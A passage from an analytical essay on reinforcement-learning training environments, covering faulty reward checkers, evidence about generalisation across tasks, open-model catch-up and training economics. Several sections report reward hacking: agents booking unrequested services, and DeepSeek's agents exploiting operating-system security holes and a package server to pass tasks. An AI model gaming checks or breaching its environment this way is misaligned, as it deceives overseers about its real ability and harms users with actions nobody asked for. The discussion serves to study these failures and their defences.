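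The $20,000 per website is an analysts' estimate. Neither it nor the prices per task that Barber and Denain collected include the cost of discovering during training that a checker was wrong.

### How a faulty checker teaches the wrong behaviour

The first day-spa task has such a fault. A customer asks for a Swedish massage. The checker awards full marks if it finds one booked in her name, so a model that also booked her a facial and a manicure would get the same reward as one that followed her instructions.

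A harder version has a checker that may be too strict. The customer wants a massage with "nothing too hard on the pressure", and the checker accepts only a massage that the database labels as light. GLM-5.1 failed about a third of its attempts, nearly always because it chose a massage known for gentle, flowing movements but labelled as medium. Prime Intellect blames the model for relying on general knowledge instead of the database. A real customer might have been happy with the choice, in which case training would discourage a reasonable decision.

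Faults in a checker do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts attempt a problem legitimately and fail, while one passes by exploiting a fault. The GRPO formula gives the exploit an advantage of √15, or about +3.9, and each failed attempt −0.26. Training then makes the exploit more likely in the next batch. If half the legitimate attempts had succeeded, the exploit's advantage would have been only about +1, and training would also have reinforced the many legitimate solutions.

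While training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek frequently saw agents try to exploit faults. Some used recently disclosed security holes in the operating system, and others got answers from a server that supplied software packages. DeepSeek responded by restricting what agents could reach, and it counted any attempt that crashed the environment as a failure.

A better reward can also penalise unwanted actions. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), an agent that causes a side effect nobody asked for gets a reward of at most zero, however well it does the rest of the task. Under this rule, Sarah's extra manicure would have left the model with no positive reward. But somebody has to specify what counts as a side effect in each environment, which takes time and makes the environment more expensive.

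Variety doesn't necessarily reduce the harm. If one generator writes a thousand environments and none of them checks for extra actions, a model that books carelessly is rewarded in all of them, just as one that checks its work would be. Training could then teach a bad habit as generally as a good one. DeepSeek has several agents attempt each coding task and another inspect their work for loopholes. This should catch many faults, but it adds to the cost of environments that are supposed to be cheap.

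### Developers' own comparisons

DeepSeek trained an early version of V3.2 only on its synthetic tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget. Scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. An earlier model trained by reinforcement learning only on code and search showed no such improvement. The synthetic set has 4,417 tasks, while V3.2's full training used about 75,000 for code and search, so the kind of task seems to have mattered more than the number.

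This is some evidence that variety helps, since agents that practised only code and search lacked something the synthetic tasks supplied. But it is equally good evidence that practice helps when it resembles the test, because the synthetic tasks and τ²-Bench both have an agent look things up with custom tools and satisfy a list of conditions. DeepSeek says it never trained on the benchmarks' own environments or tools, so the agents couldn't have memorised them, but they could still have practised the same kind of work. Training on 4,417 tasks from one synthetic environment would have helped to separate the two explanations.

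Xiaomi reports almost the opposite result. As it trained a model on about 120,000 code environments, the model's scores also rose on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The two companies started from different models and used different amounts of training, so their results don't directly conflict. Xiaomi didn't compare the run with one that used fewer environments and the same number of rollouts, so the wider improvement could have come from the amount of training rather than the number of environments.

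Some developers train skills separately, which suggests that practice in one environment doesn't strongly help in all the others. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain when it made V4, then combined their skills in one model by distillation. Solar Open 2 combines twelve specialists in the same way. Xiaomi says it chose this approach partly because improving one skill in a shared model can make others worse. Specialists are also convenient because separate teams can work on them at the same time.

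NVIDIA instead trains on all its environments together. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports steady gains on many benchmarks during a single run, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) found that this training matched or beat heavy supervised training in every domain tested. A mixed run can therefore teach many skills without making others worse. But the mixture included practice in most of those domains, so the gains don't show how well the model would do in a domain left out of training.

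### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Amodei claims that training on checkable tasks already improves models' performance on uncheckable ones. If true, this would greatly extend what RLVR can do. He told Patel that if he is wrong, many abilities will still carry over, but models won't fully master uncheckable tasks. He gave no figures, and the other evidence is mixed.

Xiaomi's report describes a final training stage that combined specialists in fields such as coding, search and mathematics into one model. Xiaomi had no specialist better than the model itself for creative writing or for a set of difficult user requests, so any change in those two areas was largely a side effect of learning other things. The score on difficult requests rose from 50.0 to 54.1, but the score for creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2. These are single scores, and some of the specialists had also trained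 on judged answers rather than strictly checkable ones. Still, the two scores don't show a general improvement in uncheckable work.

Released models are poor evidence of whether training on checkable tasks improves writing or planning, because developers also train them directly on tasks that a program can't check. DeepSeek had a second model grade V3.2's answers on general tasks against separate criteria for each question. Xiaomi did much the same for helpfulness and safety. Any improvement in such a model's writing could come entirely from this graded training. A proper test would train a copy of a model only on tasks that a program can check, then ask people to compare its essays or plans with the original's without knowing which model wrote them.

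### Why open models catch up quickly

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that this short gap is evidence that data drives most progress. Competitors can train on a closed model's answers, but they can't see its training settings or small design improvements. If these mattered most, he says, catching up would be harder.

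The weakness in this argument is that a model's answers benefit from everything that went into making it. If a company discovered a secret algorithm that doubled how much its model learned from each task, a competitor could still copy much of the resulting skill by training on the model's answers, without discovering the algorithm. Quick copying therefore shows that answers are useful data, but is little evidence of how the first model learned to give them.

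Open models could also catch up for other reasons. Developers publish many of their methods, including GRPO, and a company that knows something is possible wastes less effort on approaches that fail. Competitors may also buy training environments from the same suppliers. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments did much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. The explanation based on shared suppliers supports Patel's emphasis on data, although it doesn't depend on copying closed models.

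The size of the lag also depends on the test. In December 2025, DeepSeek thought the gap on complex tasks was widening. It blamed inefficient processing of long inputs, too little compute for post-training and weak generalisation by agents. By September 2026, it credited "essentially all" of the post-training gains in V4.1-Flash to the scale, diversity and verifiability of its data and environments. DeepSeek doesn't sell environments, so this is strong support for the importance of data, but it grouped the three properties together. Its training curves rise with more practice in one harness as well as in several, so we can't tell how much diversity added.

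Patel also sees developers' purchases of specialised data as a sign that models generalise poorly. OpenAI's purchases of hundreds of copied websites make most sense if skills carry over partly from one site to another, or if OpenAI mainly wants reliability on the most popular sites. Most of the copies would be a waste of money if practice on a few sites were enough for all the others, and if skills didn't carry over at all, a few hundred copies would hardly prepare an agent for the millions of sites on the web.

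### Strong benchmarks and uneven work

Frontier models have improved quickly on general tests, including the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but a model can be excellent at one kind of work and mediocre at another. In DeepSeek's December 2025 comparison, GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 AIME and 29.0% on Toolathlon's long office tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.1% and 35.2%. This unevenness fits Patel's view that models are best where they have practised most. A simpler possible explanation is that long tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake.

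DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash matches closed frontier models on standard agent benchmarks and can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, but still trails much larger models on scientific work that needs expert knowledge. More environments may not close this gap, because part of it seems to arise before reinforcement learning begins. On a test of factual knowledge, V4.1-Flash's base model scored 42.3%, while the base model of the larger V4-Pro scored 55.2%.

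Tests of professional work can also leave out some of the hardest parts of a job. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, graders judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as an expert's about 71% of the time. The model received a written request and the necessary files, but an employee often has to work out what the request should be and which files matter. General agency would be most useful in those situations.

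The effect of diverse environments is very hard to identify from any of these results, because developers usually add tasks, environments and rollouts at once and change the model as well. For example, between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek nearly doubled the number of parameters, used more pretraining text, added images and redesigned the architecture.

Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so the improvement must have come from later training. If they are right, comparing these models mostly controls for pretraining. But the later models also had more compute, more tasks and probably better algorithms, so the comparison is good evidence for reinforcement learning in general but weak evidence for the value of varied environments.

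As with ARC-AGI-3, the harness alone can change a score. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, V3.2 scored 51.4%. It scored 67.6% with a version of the harness that deleted the record of earlier tool calls when the context filled up and let the model continue.

Some training environments also closely resemble the tests. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA built a financial research environment that targets the abilities measured by a particular benchmark, and gave the model the same tools in training and evaluation. This is a sensible way to make a useful financial assistant, but a higher score on that benchmark would be very weak evidence of how well the model would handle different tools. To measure general ability, outside researchers would need tests that developers hadn't seen when they chose their environments.

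### When inefficiency doesn't matter

Developers may not need models to learn as efficiently as people. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not finish before retirement age, and even a trained programmer can work on only one project at a time. A model can read all those programs at once, and Patel points out that developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions.

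Suppose a developer spends $10 million to teach a model one skill and customers use it 100 million times:

$$\frac{\$10{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000}=\$0.10\text{ per use}$$

If a person could learn the same skill for $1,000, the model's training would be 10,000 times as expensive, but it would still add only 10 cents to the cost of each use. A method that learned from a hundredth of the practice might save almost 10 cents per use, which would be useful but wouldn't decide whether the product made money. Common office work could therefore be profitable to automate even if Patel is completely right about sample efficiency.

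If customers use a rare skill only 10,000 times, the same training adds $1,000 to the cost of each use, and most people would hire an expert instead. If each use saves the customer $5 after running costs, the developer needs 2 million uses to recover the investment. Many jobs combine a few common tasks with many rare ones, so a model can do most of the work by volume and still be unable to replace the worker.

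Knowledge that belongs to one firm has a similar problem. If 200 employees each follow their company's own approval procedure five times a day, they use it 250,000 times over 250 working days, and $10 million of training would add $40 to the cost of each use in the first year. The developer might also be unable to see the documents it needed to build the environment. If the model can learn the procedure from a 50,000-token manual, it would be much cheaper to have it read the manual at the start of every session. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that costs 10 cents a session, or $25,000 a year.

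When conditions change, a developer has less time over which to spread the cost of training. Suppose the 100 million uses take two years, but the software or the rules change enough every three months that the model has to relearn the skill. Eight rounds of training at full price would add 80 cents per use instead of 10. Later rounds would usually cost less, because some of the old skill would still apply. The model would also make mistakes between each change and the next round of training, whereas an employee could start adjusting the same day.
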